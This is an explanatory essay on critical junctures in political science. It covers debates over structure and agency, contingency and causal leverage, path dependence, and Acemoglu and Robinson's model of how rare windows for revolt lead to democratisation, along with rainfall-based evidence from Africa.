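# Structure and agency in critical junctures, and how to model rare windows for collective action

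## What is a critical juncture, and what do structure and agency mean?

A critical juncture is a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect a lasting outcome. Political scientists and historical sociologists use the idea to explain why countries that were once alike ended up with different party systems, regimes or levels of wealth, and why those differences lasted after the conflicts that produced them had ended. The idea assumes that institutions mostly reproduce themselves for long stretches, interrupted by brief phases in which people could have changed their direction. Scholars disagree about how much the outcome of those phases depends on the people who act in them and how much was already settled by the conditions they inherited. This matters for forecasting as well as for history, because a forecaster can measure existing conditions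 if they settle most of the outcome, but otherwise has to predict choices that nobody has made yet.

### Some terms

Structure means the conditions that actors face and cannot quickly change, such as institutions, wealth, technology and the distribution of power. If a minister wants land reform in a country where forty families own most of the land, their ownership is part of the structure he faces. Agency is the capacity of individuals or groups to choose among options that are actually available to them. The minister has agency if he could either compromise with the families or bypass them by calling an election, and could survive either choice. He has much less if the army would depose him for calling the election, even if the constitution allows it.

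An institution is a lasting arrangement that constrains what people do. Capoccia and Kelemen's *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007) applies the term to single organisations such as a trade union, relations between organisations such as a party system, public policies and whole political regimes. An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. For example, the rule that French drivers keep to the right is an institution, and their obedience to it is an equilibrium. They would mostly obey it even without police, because a driver who moved to the left alone would meet oncoming traffic.

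Some equilibria suit almost nobody. In a collective action problem, a group would gain by acting together, but each member would rather leave the burden or risk to others. For example, a hundred thousand people in a capital might want to remove a dictator who would fall if half of them filled the main square. Each person who goes adds almost nothing to the chance of success but takes on the full risk of arrest, so everyone waits at home for the others and the dictator stays. Occasionally something changes these incentives, such as the police deserting or a rigged election bringing people into the streets at the same time. A window is a temporary state in which a group can act together effectively.

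### How the idea developed

Collier and Munck (2022), in *Tradition and Innovation in Critical Juncture Research*, trace the idea of a critical juncture to Max Weber's image of switchmen who choose the tracks along which action then runs. They date the research tradition itself from 1967, when Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan explained the party systems of 1960s Western Europe by three "crucial junctures" in each nation's history. Lipset and Rokkan started from a known outcome and worked back to its roots. They wrote of "decisions and developments", but their analysis, as Capoccia and Kelemen remark, left little room for anybody's decisions.

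Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier gave the concept its modern form in *Shaping the Political Arena* (1991), a study of eight Latin American countries. Each country went through what the Colliers call an incorporation period, the first sustained and at least partly successful attempt by the state to support and shape an organised labour movement. In some countries the state led the process and kept workers politically quiet; in others a party led it and mobilised them. The Colliers argued that these different routes led to different regimes decades later. They defined a critical juncture as a period of significant change that takes distinct forms in different countries and is hypothesised to leave distinct legacies. They were noncommittal about the role of choice, holding that some junctures allowed "considerable discretion" while in others the supposed choice was deeply embedded in earlier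 conditions.

James Mahoney gave choice a larger role. In his 2002 book on Central America, he defined critical junctures as choice points at which actors adopt one of two or more alternatives, after which returning to the starting point becomes progressively harder. He wrote that many of them are "moments of relative structural indeterminism". In a 2000 article quoted in *Path dependency and contingency* (2012), he had reserved the term "path dependence" for sequences in which contingent events (events that could have gone otherwise) set off patterns with "deterministic properties".

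In 2007, Capoccia and Kelemen defined a critical juncture as a relatively short period with a "substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest". They complained that most scholars who used the concept did so casually, to mark the beginning or end of a story about stability.

"Relatively short" means short compared with how long the legacy lasts. A decade can be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for an outcome a year later. Absolute length matters too, because the longer a fluid period lasts, the more likely it is that some old constraint will take hold again. Capoccia and Kelemen also rule out slow, cumulative causes. If pressure builds for forty years and then passes a threshold, the change may be sudden, but its probability was rising all along, and there was no short period in which a decision mattered far more than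 usual.

"Heightened" means higher than both before and after the juncture. Suppose that in ordinary years a king's decision to summon or dismiss parliament shifts the chance that the monarchy survives the century by two percentage points, and that in one particular summer the same decision shifts it by forty. That summer is a candidate for a critical juncture. An actor's leverage is the size of this shift, meaning how much the probability of an outcome changes when only the actor's choice changes.

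The two authors also propose a score for how critical a juncture was:

C = [(P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁)] × ln(T₁ / T₀)

Here P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, P₁ is its probability afterwards, T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. Their example compares a decision made years before the outcome, which raised its probability from 0.1 to 0.6, with one made a few hours before, which raised it from 0.9 to 0.95. The bracketed term is about 0.33 for the early decision and 0.05 for the late one. The logarithm accounts for time. For a ten-year juncture, it is about 2.3 if the outcome comes a century later and about −2.3 if it comes one year later. A negative score means that the period was not a critical juncture for that outcome.

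They offer this formula as an aid to thought and do not expect historians to compute it. Even as an aid it is incomplete, because it measures how far the probability moved during the period but not what moved it. A famine that nobody chose could score as high as a coup. To tell whether choices caused the change, one needs to estimate leverage in the sense above, which is much harder.

### Path dependence, and an urn

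Critical junctures are worth studying because their outcomes last, which is usually explained by path dependence. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) distinguishes a broad sense of the term, in which earlier events merely affect later ones, from a narrow sense, in which early steps in one direction make further steps in the same direction more likely. He adopts the narrow sense because the broad one says little more than that history matters. In a path-dependent process in this narrow sense, switching to a once plausible alternative becomes harder over time.

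Pierson illustrates the logic with an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball. After each random draw, the person drawing returns the ball and adds another of the same colour. The first draw has a 1/2 chance of being red. If it is red, the urn then holds two reds and one blue, so the chance of red on the second draw is 2/3. If that draw is also red, the urn holds three reds and one blue, and the chance rises to 3/4. The probability of three reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, compared with 1/8 for three heads in a row from a fair coin.

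Over thousands of draws, the share of red balls settles at a steady value. That value can't be predicted at the start, because every share from nearly none to nearly all is equally likely, and repeating the experiment will produce a different one. The early draws affect it most. Whether the first ball is red or blue changes the expected final share of red by a third (2/3 against 1/3). The second draw changes it by a quarter, the tenth by a twelfth, and the hundredth by 1/102, or about one percentage point.

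The urn is a good model of how a window for change closes but a poor model of how one opens, because it starts at its most open and leverage only declines from there. A critical juncture has a constrained period before it as well as after. Pierson himself notes that models with just two possible resting points are probably closer to social life than an urn with a continuum of them.

The urn model also has no one making decisions. The economist Brian Arthur, whose work Pierson draws on, told a similar story about an island where cars have just arrived and drivers pick a side of the road. Small accidents, such as a dog running into the road, lead more drivers to use one side, and the rest follow. Capoccia and Kelemen reply that in Europe ordinary drivers had little to do with the outcome. After some years of uncertainty, the authorities in Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794,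 and Napoleon's conquests then carried it to the Low Countries, Switzerland, Germany, Poland and parts of Spain and Italy. In politics, some people's choices count for far more than others', so a model that treats every draw as equal and random leaves out power.

### Critical for what, and what if nothing changes?

Capoccia and Kelemen argue that a juncture is critical only with respect to a particular institution, which the scholar has to name, and they object to historians' habit of calling a whole era a turning point. A period that remade a country's party system may not have changed its type of regime. Many institutions survive revolutions and lost wars largely intact, and a single institution can face its own juncture while the country around it is calm. Collier and Munck (2017), in *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges*, distinguish a shock from the critical juncture that may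 follow it. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a shock to the United States, but in the account by Sidney Tarrow that they cite, the critical juncture was the burst of innovation in the American legal system that followed. A shock may also lead to no juncture. The Colliers found that even the Great Depression did not directly contribute to the labour politics they were studying.

Periods in which change was possible but narrowly failed are harder to classify. Capoccia and Kelemen call these near misses and count them as critical junctures. They reason that if the outcome was open, a return to the old arrangement was one of the possibilities, and the fact that it happened doesn't make the period any less open. This is also why P₀ in their formula is the lowest probability before or *during* the juncture. For example, if a democracy's chance of surviving falls from 0.9 to 0.3 in a crisis,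 then recovers to 0.9 when the government bans a private militia in time, comparing only the probabilities before and after the crisis would miss the drop.

Near misses are useful in practice because scholars need them to test explanations of change and to estimate how often openings lead to it. Capoccia's earlier work on interwar Europe covered both democracies that broke down and democracies whose leaders' decisions helped save them. Had he looked only at the breakdowns, he could not have told whether the decisions he blamed were also common among the survivors. Likewise, if ten openings occur and three end in lasting change, a scholar who collects only those three will conclude that openings always lead to change.

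David Collier and Gerardo Munck define a critical juncture as a large, rapid, discontinuous change that produces a legacy, an effect that persists after its original cause has gone. This excludes most near misses, since, as they wrote in 2017, "no legacy, no critical juncture." A legacy need not be permanent, and Collier and Collier's *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* treats its eventual end as inevitable. Collier and Munck think the amount of contingency in a juncture has to be determined case by case.

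There is a good argument for this, because if every critical juncture is by definition a time of unusual freedom, nobody can discover that some of them were not. Capoccia and Kelemen can reply that the question is still empirical, since a scholar must show that choices mattered more than usual before using the label. Their definition is harder to support with evidence, because it requires claims about things that never happened. They suggest looking only at options that the actors had, considered and narrowly rejected, since archives often hold as much about these as about the options taken. The other definition requires scholars to see the legacy first, so they cannot recognise a critical juncture while living through one, which is awkward for historians of the present. Of the two, only Capoccia and Kelemen's 2007 definition can be used to estimate the chances of change in advance.

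### Prior conditions or decisions

Scholars disagree about causes as well as definitions. Dan Slater and Erica Simmons (2010) emphasise "critical antecedents", differences between countries that exist before a shared shock and combine with agency during the juncture to produce different results. They accept that people make choices. But according to Capoccia in *Critical Junctures* (2016), they argue that the choices of particular leaders are hard to generalise about, so a scholar who wants a theory will make more progress by studying the antecedent conditions.

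Soifer (2009), in *What is a Critical Juncture?*, distinguishes permissive conditions, which loosen the constraints on agency or contingency, from productive conditions, which act while the constraints are loose and produce the divergence between cases. A defeat in war that leaves a government without a loyal army might be permissive, and a well-organised peasant party with a programme ready might be productive. Both are needed, because the defeat creates the opening that the party uses to pursue its programme. The divergence makes a critical juncture only if something reinforces it after the juncture closes. Capoccia groups this account with approaches that emphasise prior conditions, but notes that Soifer calls himself "agnostic" about how much weight conditions and choices each deserve.

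Mahoney and Capoccia emphasize decisions. Capoccia argues that favourable conditions often last for decades without producing change. His example is Thomas Ertman's study of the British Reform Act of 1832. Demand for parliamentary reform dated back to the mid-eighteenth century, rising in hard times and falling in good ones, but Ertman attributes the breakthrough to a series of decisions between 1827 and 1835, including personal choices by Robert Peel and the Duke of Wellington. In Stathis Kalyvas's work on Christian democratic parties, agency mattered even though nobody got the outcome they wanted. The Catholic Church and conservative politicians both opposed creating such parties, but the parties emerged from the moves each made against liberal anticlericalism, and different moves would have led to a different outcome. In France, no such party appeared even though the conditions looked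 right.

Scholars don't divide neatly into structure and agency camps. Capoccia cites a 2003 essay by Ira Katznelson among works that attend to choice, while Collier and Munck list it among works that see junctures as strongly shaped by what came before. Both readings are possible because nearly everyone in the debate accepts that conditions limit the options and that people then choose among them. They disagree about whether conditions or choices explain why cases diverge. To test this for a given institution, researchers would ideally compare countries with matching conditions whose leaders chose differently, or countries with different conditions whose leaders chose alike. Such pairs are scarce, and even in a good one, an unnoticed difference in conditions might explain why the leaders chose as they did.

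## Does contingent mean random?

Scholars who stress choice usually call the outcomes of critical junctures contingent, meaning that they could have been different if some earlier event or choice had been different. Readers can easily take the word to mean "random". In *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences*, Ballinger (2008) found that social scientists and historians use it in eight distinct ways, including to mean chance, free will, chaos, path dependence and plain "depends on". Some of these uses conflict. For instance, two economic geographers link contingency to agency and context to structure, while other writers use contingency to mean context. Ballinger concluded that most authors would do better to avoid the word.

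The word "contingent" is still usable if one distinguishes whether anything caused the outcome, whether anyone could have predicted it, and whether a small change would have altered it.

### Cause, prediction and sensitivity

Ballinger retells a story about a hunter with excellent aim who fires at a buck and watches it run off unharmed. He walks along the bullet's path and finds a freshly broken branch, which a breeze had blown into the line of fire. The miss had ordinary causes, the hunter could not have predicted it, and if the breeze had come a second later, the buck would be dead. Many of history's famous accidents are like this, which may be why people assume the three answers always go together.

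Whether an event has causes, whether a small change could have altered it, and whether someone can predict it are separate questions. Suppose a country has just voted in a landslide but officials haven't announced the count. The voters caused the result and no small change would have altered it, yet a visitor who has seen no polls can't predict it. When a signalman sets the points at a railway junction by the timetable, anyone with a copy can predict where a train will go, but one pull on the lever would send it to a different town. Even events without causes can be predictable in aggregate. Most physicists hold that nothing fixes the moment at which a particular radium atom decays, yet they can predict very precisely what share of a gram will decay in a year.

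Determinism is the belief that any state of the world is compatible with only one later state. In *Nature and history*, a thesis on how historians explain science, Bouterse (2016) argues that contingency is almost completely independent of determinism, because deterministic histories can either spread apart or come together. Two histories that start one unit apart will be 1,024 units apart after a century if the gap doubles every decade, but only about a thousandth of a unit apart if it halves. Both rules are deterministic, but the starting point makes much difference to the result only under the doubling rule.

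Bouterse's example is the attempt to assassinate Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914. The fact that there was an attempt is consistent with both his death and his survival, so even a determinist can sensibly say that he might have lived. The First World War was contingent on his death if most of the possible histories in which he survives avoid the war, and close to inevitable if most of them lead to it by some other route, whether or not physics is deterministic.

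### What could have happened, and how easily

Capoccia and Kelemen argue that because the usual constraints on action loosen during a critical juncture, researchers have to analyse "what happened in the context of what could have happened", a phrase they quote from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. A historian can use hindsight to identify when things changed, but also needs foresight, meaning a reconstruction of the options as they looked to people who did not know the ending. Without foresight, the historian would overlook near misses. A good narrative also covers, as far as the evidence allows, the likely consequences of the options that the actors rejected.

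Berlin's phrase is weak because a great many things could have happened. Capoccia and Kelemen consider only options that the actors really had, and they rule out comparisons over periods so long that other things would not have stayed equal. Even with these limits, there is no measure of how easily events could have gone the other way.

Ben-Menahem (1997), in *Historical contingency*, defines an outcome as more contingent the more sensitive it is to initial conditions, and more necessary the less sensitive it is. Virmajoki (2024), in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals*, illustrates this with the solar eclipse of 1919, when Arthur Eddington used photographs of stars near the sun to confirm Einstein's prediction of how far gravity bends light. Worse weather that day would have prevented the observation, so the observation was highly contingent, even though the weather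 had causes. Ben-Menahem's account also allows history to have tendencies without having a purpose, since many starting points may lead to the same outcome. And it allows human action to make a difference without settling whether the will is free.

Ballinger would object to part of this. He distinguishes chaos, meaning extreme sensitivity inside a closed deterministic system, from contingency, which he thinks comes from outside interference like the hunter's branch. He cites the historian J. B. Bury, who thought a meteorite killing the young Napoleon would have been the purest contingency. For Bury, an assassin who hated Napoleon's policies would have been a less pure one, because the killer's motive was connected to what made the death important. The distinction is real, but it depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary. A meteorologist who had included the breeze in the system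 would not have called it outside interference. For forecasting, it seems more useful to ask how far a disturbance moves the result than where it came from.

Biologists have their own version of the problem. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked whether evolution would give the same results if the tape of life were replayed, and *Replaying Life's Tape* (Beatty 2006) showed that his answer contained two ideas of contingency. One is unpredictability, where the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. Only a few of the many kinds of animal in the early Cambrian seas lasted, and if they were no better adapted than the rest, a replay might preserve other lineages and leave out the ancestors of humans. The other idea is causal dependence, where different starting points lead to different outcomes. Neither whales nor fish have legs, but whales have rudimentary pelvises because their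 ancestors walked. Beatty contrasts this with a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from anywhere inside the rim, so its final position doesn't show where it started.

Beatty combines the two and describes a historically contingent sequence as one in which the earlier states were necessary for the outcome, or nearly so, but not sufficient. The two kinds of contingency have sources with opposite effects, since random mutation makes the future depend less on the past while inherited constraints make it depend more. A critical juncture needs both kinds of contingency. While it lasts, the same conditions must be able to lead to more than one result, and afterwards the future must depend on which result occurred. A country that returned to the same regime whatever its leaders did would be like the marble. It would have no critical junctures that ended in lasting change, however surprising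 its politics were from week to week.

An outcome also looks more contingent when it is described in more detail. Beatty discusses a study by Jonathan Losos and colleagues of *Anolis* lizards on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. No species lives on more than one of the islands, yet each island has a short-legged species adapted to twigs and a longer-legged one adapted to tree trunks and the ground. The body types recur, like the marble's resting place, even though the species differ. Similarly, the fall of a dictatorship may be robust to small changes even though its fall in March to a group of colonels was not.

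In *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* (2019), García-Montoya and Mahoney call an event critical if it was contingent and also had a large causal influence on how a particular case turned out. An event is contingent if it was unlikely given well-specified expectations. They measure contingency by the share of possible worlds (imagined variants of the case) in which the event does not happen. If a president survives an assassination attempt in 80 of every 100 variants, her death scores 80 per cent for contingency.

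An event's causal importance depends on how necessary and how sufficient it was for the outcome. It was necessary to the extent that the outcome would not have happened without it, and sufficient to the extent that the outcome would have followed even in somewhat different circumstances. To judge this, the researcher looks for the smallest change to history that would break the link between event and outcome, and asks how large that change is. A critical event must score well above 50 per cent on necessity or sufficiency, and well above zero on both. Surprising events that lack causal importance are noise. In gradual explanations, many small, unremarkable causes push in the same direction and no single event is critical.

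Separating surprise from influence is useful, but nobody can count possible worlds, so in practice the contingency score depends on someone's expectations. The president's death might score 80 per cent for a scholar who knows only the country's institutions, and 30 per cent for one who knows that her bodyguards had been bribed. Requiring surprise also means that the signalman's pull on the lever doesn't count as critical, even though it decides where the train goes, because everybody knew he would pull it. García-Montoya and Mahoney accept such exclusions, and say that non-critical events often explain outcomes best. But surprise is the wrong requirement for anyone who wants to know where choice matters.

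### Do choices have causes?

Collier and Munck object that several authors, including Mahoney as well as Capoccia and Kelemen, treat critical junctures as periods in which choices "cause outcomes but are themselves not caused". This would be a serious fault, because an explanation that stopped at a leader's decision would omit what readers most want to know, which is why the leader made it. The claim that the decision had no cause would also be impossible to support, because a historian can show that nobody has found a cause but can hardly show that there was none.

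The charge seems only partly fair. Capoccia and Kelemen write that structural influences are "significantly relaxed" during a juncture, not that choices have no causes. They also want historians to reconstruct the actors' goals and preferences, and they see advantages in game theory, which explains choices by their payoffs. Mahoney's wording is more open to the charge. In a passage that Ballinger quotes, he defines contingency as the inability of theory to predict or explain a specific outcome, even in terms of probabilities. Strictly, this definition describes a limit of theory, but it is easy to read as a claim that the outcome itself was random.

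A choice can have causes even if large-scale structure doesn't determine it. Suppose a general refuses to fire on a crowd because a colonel he trusts has told him his troops would mutiny, and he believes it. His beliefs, incentives and information explain the refusal quite well. But nobody could have derived it from the country's income, land ownership or the size of its army, and a different report from the colonel might have led to a massacre. Historians of science often explain events this way. Bouterse points to Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer, who deny that the victory of Robert Boyle's experimental method over Thomas Hobbes's objections was inevitable, but still explain it by the politics of Restoration England.

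This reply fails if generals in poor countries nearly always hear that their troops are unreliable and generals in rich ones nearly never do. In that case, wealth determines the choice by way of the breakfast report, and the structural explanation is right after all. We can test this by checking how well measurements of structure predict the choices.

Ballinger thinks social scientists should also say whether they regard human action as free or as the product of genes and environment interacting in ways too complex to trace. For most purposes they probably don't need to, because under either view they can ask what would have followed if the general had given the order.

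### Leverage

An actor's leverage puts a number on that question. If the actor can choose option a or option b, the leverage of the choice A over an outcome Y is

L = P(Y | do(A = a)) − P(Y | do(A = b))

The first term is the probability of Y if somebody reached into the situation and made the actor choose a, while leaving everything that came before as it was. The second is the same for b. A leverage of 1 means that the choice settles the matter, 0 means that it makes no difference to the chances, and a negative number means that a makes Y less likely than b does. (Capoccia and Kelemen use "temporal leverage" for something else, the length of a juncture's effects compared with the length of the juncture.)

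The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal models, and it separates making something happen from seeing it happen. Virmajoki uses the familiar example of a barometer. Suppose the reading is low on a quarter of days, and storms follow on 70 per cent of those days and 10 per cent of the others. Someone who sees a low reading should expect a storm with probability 0.7. Someone who opens the case and pushes the needle down should expect one with probability 0.25, the same as on any other day, because the needle has no effect on the weather. The needle's leverage is therefore 0, even though the probability of a storm is 0.6 higher on days with a low reading.

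Political choices are harder to assess because only part of their apparent effect may be real. Imagine a hundred democracies in crisis, fifty rich and fifty poor. Leaders call an early election in forty of the rich countries and ten of the poor ones. Among the rich countries, democracy survives in 90 per cent of those that hold an early election and 80 per cent of those that don't. Among the poor ones, the figures are 40 and 30 per cent.

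A historian who compares the two groups of leaders finds that democracy survived in forty of the fifty countries that called elections and in twenty of the fifty that did not, a difference of 40 percentage points. But an election raises the chance of survival by only 10 points in both rich and poor countries, so if wealth is the only thing that influences both the decision and the outcome, the leverage is 0.1. The other 30 points arise because rich countries call elections more often and their democracies survive more often. David Waldner, in a chapter that Collier and Munck summarise, calls such a common cause a backdoor path and argues that discussions of qualitative methods have failed to deal with it.

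Leverage also depends on which two options we compare. Eddington's Quaker faith gave him a special reason to bring British and German science back together, and Virmajoki asks what would have happened to the eclipse observation if Eddington had not been a Quaker. He might have had some other religion, or he might have lost his faith in humanity. These alternatives lead to very different histories, so the question has no answer until we choose between them.

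The options must also be real. Bouterse notes that Caesar could not have flown across the Rubicon, and that Caesar wearing a watch is physically possible but does not fit what we know of ancient Rome. One could calculate a leverage for either, but it would not tell us anything about Caesar's agency.

### A coin and a switch

Suppose two systems each produce Y half the time. In the first, a fair coin decides the outcome, and an actor has a button that does nothing. In the second, an actor sets a switch to a or b, and Y occurs if and only if the setting is a. A forecaster who knows how the switch works but knows nothing about the actor gives each setting a probability of one half.

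| | Coin | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast probability of Y | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of Y if the actor must choose a | 0.5 | 1 |
| Probability of Y if the actor must choose b | 0.5 | 0 |
| Leverage | 0 | 1 |

The forecasts are identical, and Y occurs equally often in both systems over the long run. The systems differ in what would happen if the actor chose differently and in how much the forecaster could gain by learning more. If we score each forecast by its squared error, a forecast of 0.5 always has an error of 0.25. A forecaster who learns what the actor has decided can cut that error to zero for the switch, but it stays at 0.25 for the coin because the actor's decision carries no information about the toss.

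So a probability near one half does not show that choice matters. Observers might rate two armies as evenly matched because the generals' decisions will settle the war, or because the weather will, and the rating alone can't tell us which. A probability near 0 or 1 doesn't show that choice is unimportant either. If nothing influences both the choice and the outcome, and the forecaster thinks the actor will choose a with probability q, then

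P(Y) = q × P(Y | do(A = a)) + (1 − q) × P(Y | do(A = b))

When q is 0.99, the forecast for the switch is 0.99, but the switch's leverage is still 1. The signalman is in this position, and so is a loyal general whom everyone expects to obey but who could bring down the regime by refusing.

Leverage also differs from sensitivity, as the coin example illustrates. A coin in flight obeys ordinary mechanics, and a slightly stronger flick would have turned heads into tails, so the result is highly contingent in Ben-Menahem's sense. Pressing the useless button might even have changed how the coin landed, by disturbing the air. But it would not have made heads any more likely, so the actor's leverage is zero. An outcome can depend on what someone did even if they had no way to steer it, and much of what historians call contingency may be of this kind.

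Leverage is more complicated for groups. Take again the dictator who will fall if fifty thousand people fill the main square. A resident who goes while everyone else stays at home has no leverage, and one who arrives to find 49,999 others there has a leverage of 1. For fifty thousand residents taken together, going rather than staying has a leverage of 1 on every day of the dictator's rule. But the "do" in the formula moves all of them at once, which they normally can't manage. A model of rare windows has to explain when they can.

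## How do Acemoglu and Robinson turn a passing chance to revolt into a lasting change?

Suppose the fifty thousand residents for once fill the square together. They have power over the dictator only until they go home, and most will be back at work by next month. The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson built a theory of democracy on the question of what a group should ask for when its power is about to run out. Their article *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001) contains the formal model, and their book *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) gives a longer version.

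In 1839 J. R. Stephens, one of the Chartists who campaigned for working men to have the vote, called universal suffrage "a knife and fork question", meaning that every working man had a right to a good coat, a good roof and a good dinner. Acemoglu and Robinson quote him in *Our Argument*, the book's second chapter, to ask why workers who were presumably strong enough to win these things directly would take the slower route of winning the vote. Their answer is that an elite that provides these things out of fear can stop once the fear has passed. The workers had de facto power, which comes from the ability to mobilise, fight or disrupt, and which seldom lasts. The vote would give them power granted by law, and laws about who governs tend to stay in place.

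### A recession in a country with two classes

Acemoglu and Robinson's model has a rich elite, which governs at the start, and a poor majority. Members of each group are identical. In each period the economy is either normal or, with a probability of less than one half, in recession. A revolution or a coup destroys part of that period's output, so less is lost in a recession, when output is lower. Acemoglu and Robinson set the model's parameters so that neither is worthwhile in normal times, which means either can be worthwhile only in a recession.

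In the model, every period under elite rule follows the same order. First, everybody learns whether there is a recession. The elite then sets a tax, whose proceeds are shared equally among all citizens, and decides whether to extend the vote. If it does, the poor outvote the rich and can set their own tax. Then the poor decide whether to revolt. A revolution always succeeds, permanently giving the poor a share of the country's assets and leaving the rich with nothing.

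The model is solved backwards from the last decision. In a recession, the poor revolt if they expect more from revolution than from the elite's offer. The elite would lose everything in a revolution, so it will offer whatever is needed to prevent one, and the cheapest offer is to tax itself while the recession lasts. Once the recession ends, so does the threat, and the elite will drop the tax. The poor know this, so they count only the current transfer and those they can expect in later recessions. If these are worth at least as much as revolution, the elite pays and stays in power. If even the tax the poor would choose is not enough to prevent revolution, the elite extends the vote, because poor voters will keep taxing the rich in good years as well.

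Acemoglu and Robinson's argument depends heavily on the assumption that promises have no effect. They consider only equilibria in which each side responds to current conditions and to moves already made in the same period, so neither side can build a reputation for keeping its word. A real elite might keep paying in good years for fear that the poor would punish a broken promise in the next recession. But that fear would be weak if recessions were rare, so allowing for it would probably change how rare recessions must be for promises to fail, without removing the problem.

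### How rare is rare enough?

A simplified version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model illustrates why the rarity of windows matters. Let y be a poor person's income per period and T the largest transfer the elite can pay, which it pays only in windows. A window opens in any period with probability q. A unit of income next period is worth β units now, and revolt is worth r in every period from now on.

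In a window, a poor person who accepts the elite's offer gets y + T now and y + qT on average in each later period. As a steady income this is worth

(1 − β)(y + T) + β(y + qT) = y + T(1 − β(1 − q))

Promises suffice if this is at least r. If y = 1, T = 0.5, β = 0.9 and r = 1.2, then 1 − 0.9(1 − q) must be at least 0.4, so q must be at least 1/3.

| Chance of a window per period (q) | Value of accepting (revolt is worth 1.2) | Elite's best response in a window | Chance of democracy within 20 periods |
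|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.07 | Extend the vote | 64% |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | Extend the vote | 88% |
| 0.3 | 1.19 | Extend the vote | Over 99% |
| 0.4 | 1.23 | Pay | 0 |
| 1 | 1.50 | Pay | 0 |

If windows are rare, the poor cannot expect another payment soon, so they will settle for nothing less than a change in who decides. The elite can prevent revolt with payments alone when windows are frequent. In the bottom row, the poor can threaten revolt in every period, so they keep receiving payments and don't need the vote.

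In this example, the elite would never have to give up power if it could commit to future transfers. A guaranteed transfer of 0.2 per period would bring the poor up to 1.2 and cost the rich much less than a democracy that took 0.5 per period. The elite gives up power because nobody can make it keep a promise to pay the smaller amount.

Acemoglu and Robinson also find in their full model that more frequent recessions make it easier to prevent revolution without democratising, because the elite's promises of future payments become more believable. Simply counting crises would therefore mislead a forecaster. In the table, democracy becomes almost certain within twenty periods when q rises from 0.05 to 0.3, but impossible when q rises a little further.

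Chance determines only whether a window opens. Once it does, each side has one best response, which anyone who knows the model's values can work out. When q is 0.1, the elite's decision in a window has a leverage of 1 over whether there is a revolution, because the poor will revolt if the elite refuses them the vote and won't if it agrees. Yet the elite's choice is as predictable as the signalman's, so only the date of the window remains to be forecast.

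It is fair to call this a structural theory, and Acemoglu and Robinson almost do so themselves. They write in *Our Argument* that regimes differ because societies "differ fundamentally in their underlying economic structures", and that this is the reason for the book's title. They add that political institutions also matter, and that people choose some of them deliberately.

### Coups, and why unequal democracies are unstable

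In a democracy, the poor also cannot make a credible promise. The rich have less to lose from a coup during a recession. The poor can offer to cut taxes to prevent one, but the rich know that the poor will want to raise them again when the recession ends. The long-run outcome depends on how attractive a revolt is and how much the rich would lose in a coup.

| Can payments in recessions prevent a revolt? | Cost of a coup in a recession | Long-run result |
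|---|---|---|
| Yes | Irrelevant | The elite keeps power and pays only in recessions |
| No | High | Democracy arrives in the first recession and lasts, with high taxes throughout |
| No | Middling | Democracy lasts, but the poor cut taxes in recessions to avert a coup |
| No | Low | One recession brings democracy, the next brings a coup, and so on |

A country in the bottom row keeps switching between regimes. If recessions come in one year out of ten, each regime lasts ten years on average. A forecaster who knew every value in the model could predict that the country would spend about half of a long history under each regime, but not who would be governing in a particular year far ahead. Acemoglu and Robinson's main example is Argentina, which got effective male suffrage in 1912, lost democracy to coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and recovered it in 1946, 1973 and 1983.

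Inequality pushes countries towards the bottom row. The wider the gap between rich and poor, the more the poor would gain from a revolution and the harder they are to buy off. Poor voters also choose higher taxes when the gap is wider, which gives the rich more to gain from a coup. So the most unequal countries don't necessarily redistribute the most, because coups keep overthrowing the democracies that redistribute.

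In their 2006 book, Acemoglu and Robinson also let the elite choose repression, which changes the prediction. In very equal countries, the poor have too little to gain from revolt to threaten the elite. In very unequal ones, the elite has so much to lose that it would rather use the army than concede. Democracy is therefore most likely to emerge at moderate levels of inequality. Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate this by placing Singapore at the equal end, South Africa before 1994 at the unequal end, and Britain and Argentina in between, but placing four countries by hand does not test the prediction.

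In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, completed land reform makes democracy safer because a smaller gap between rich and poor leaves less to redistribute. But an elite that expects reform has a reason to stage a coup first. Acemoglu and Robinson cite Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973 as cases where expected reforms may have made a coup more likely. Limits on what a majority can do give the elite less reason to stage one. In South Africa, the African National Congress accepted constitutional protections for whites, which made democracy less frightening to the people who had to concede it. But if the limits are so strict that democracy offers the poor almost nothing, the poor have no reason to call off a revolt. Somebody has to find terms that both sides will accept, and the book leaves more room for skill and judgement in finding them than the model alone does.

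### Does drought bring democracy?

Testing the theory requires something that lowers incomes temporarily and is not caused by politics. In *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity*, Brückner and Ciccone (2011) used rainfall. They combined satellite and rain-gauge records with data on income and democracy in sub-Saharan Africa from 1980 to 2004, for a total of 955 country-year observations. Their democracy score runs from −10 to +10. They compared each country with itself over time, after removing its own trend and anything that affected the whole region in a given year.

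When rainfall was 10 per cent lower, income per head was 0.79 per cent lower in the same year, and about a year later the democracy score rose by an extra 0.146 points. If rain affects politics only through income, a temporary 1 per cent fall in income raised the probability that an autocracy would become a democracy by 1.3 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.6 per cent a year. Madagascar, for instance, moved to free elections after a severe drought in 1990.

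These estimates are imprecise. The standard error on the rainfall effect is about half the effect's size, so a 95 per cent interval around the 0.146 points runs from almost zero to about 0.29. Another set of rainfall data, based on gauges alone, shows no significant link between rain and income in the same years. Brückner and Ciccone attribute this to a fall in the number of gauges, from an average of 40 per country in the 1960s to 8 after 2000. Their explanation is plausible, but the result still depends on the choice of data.

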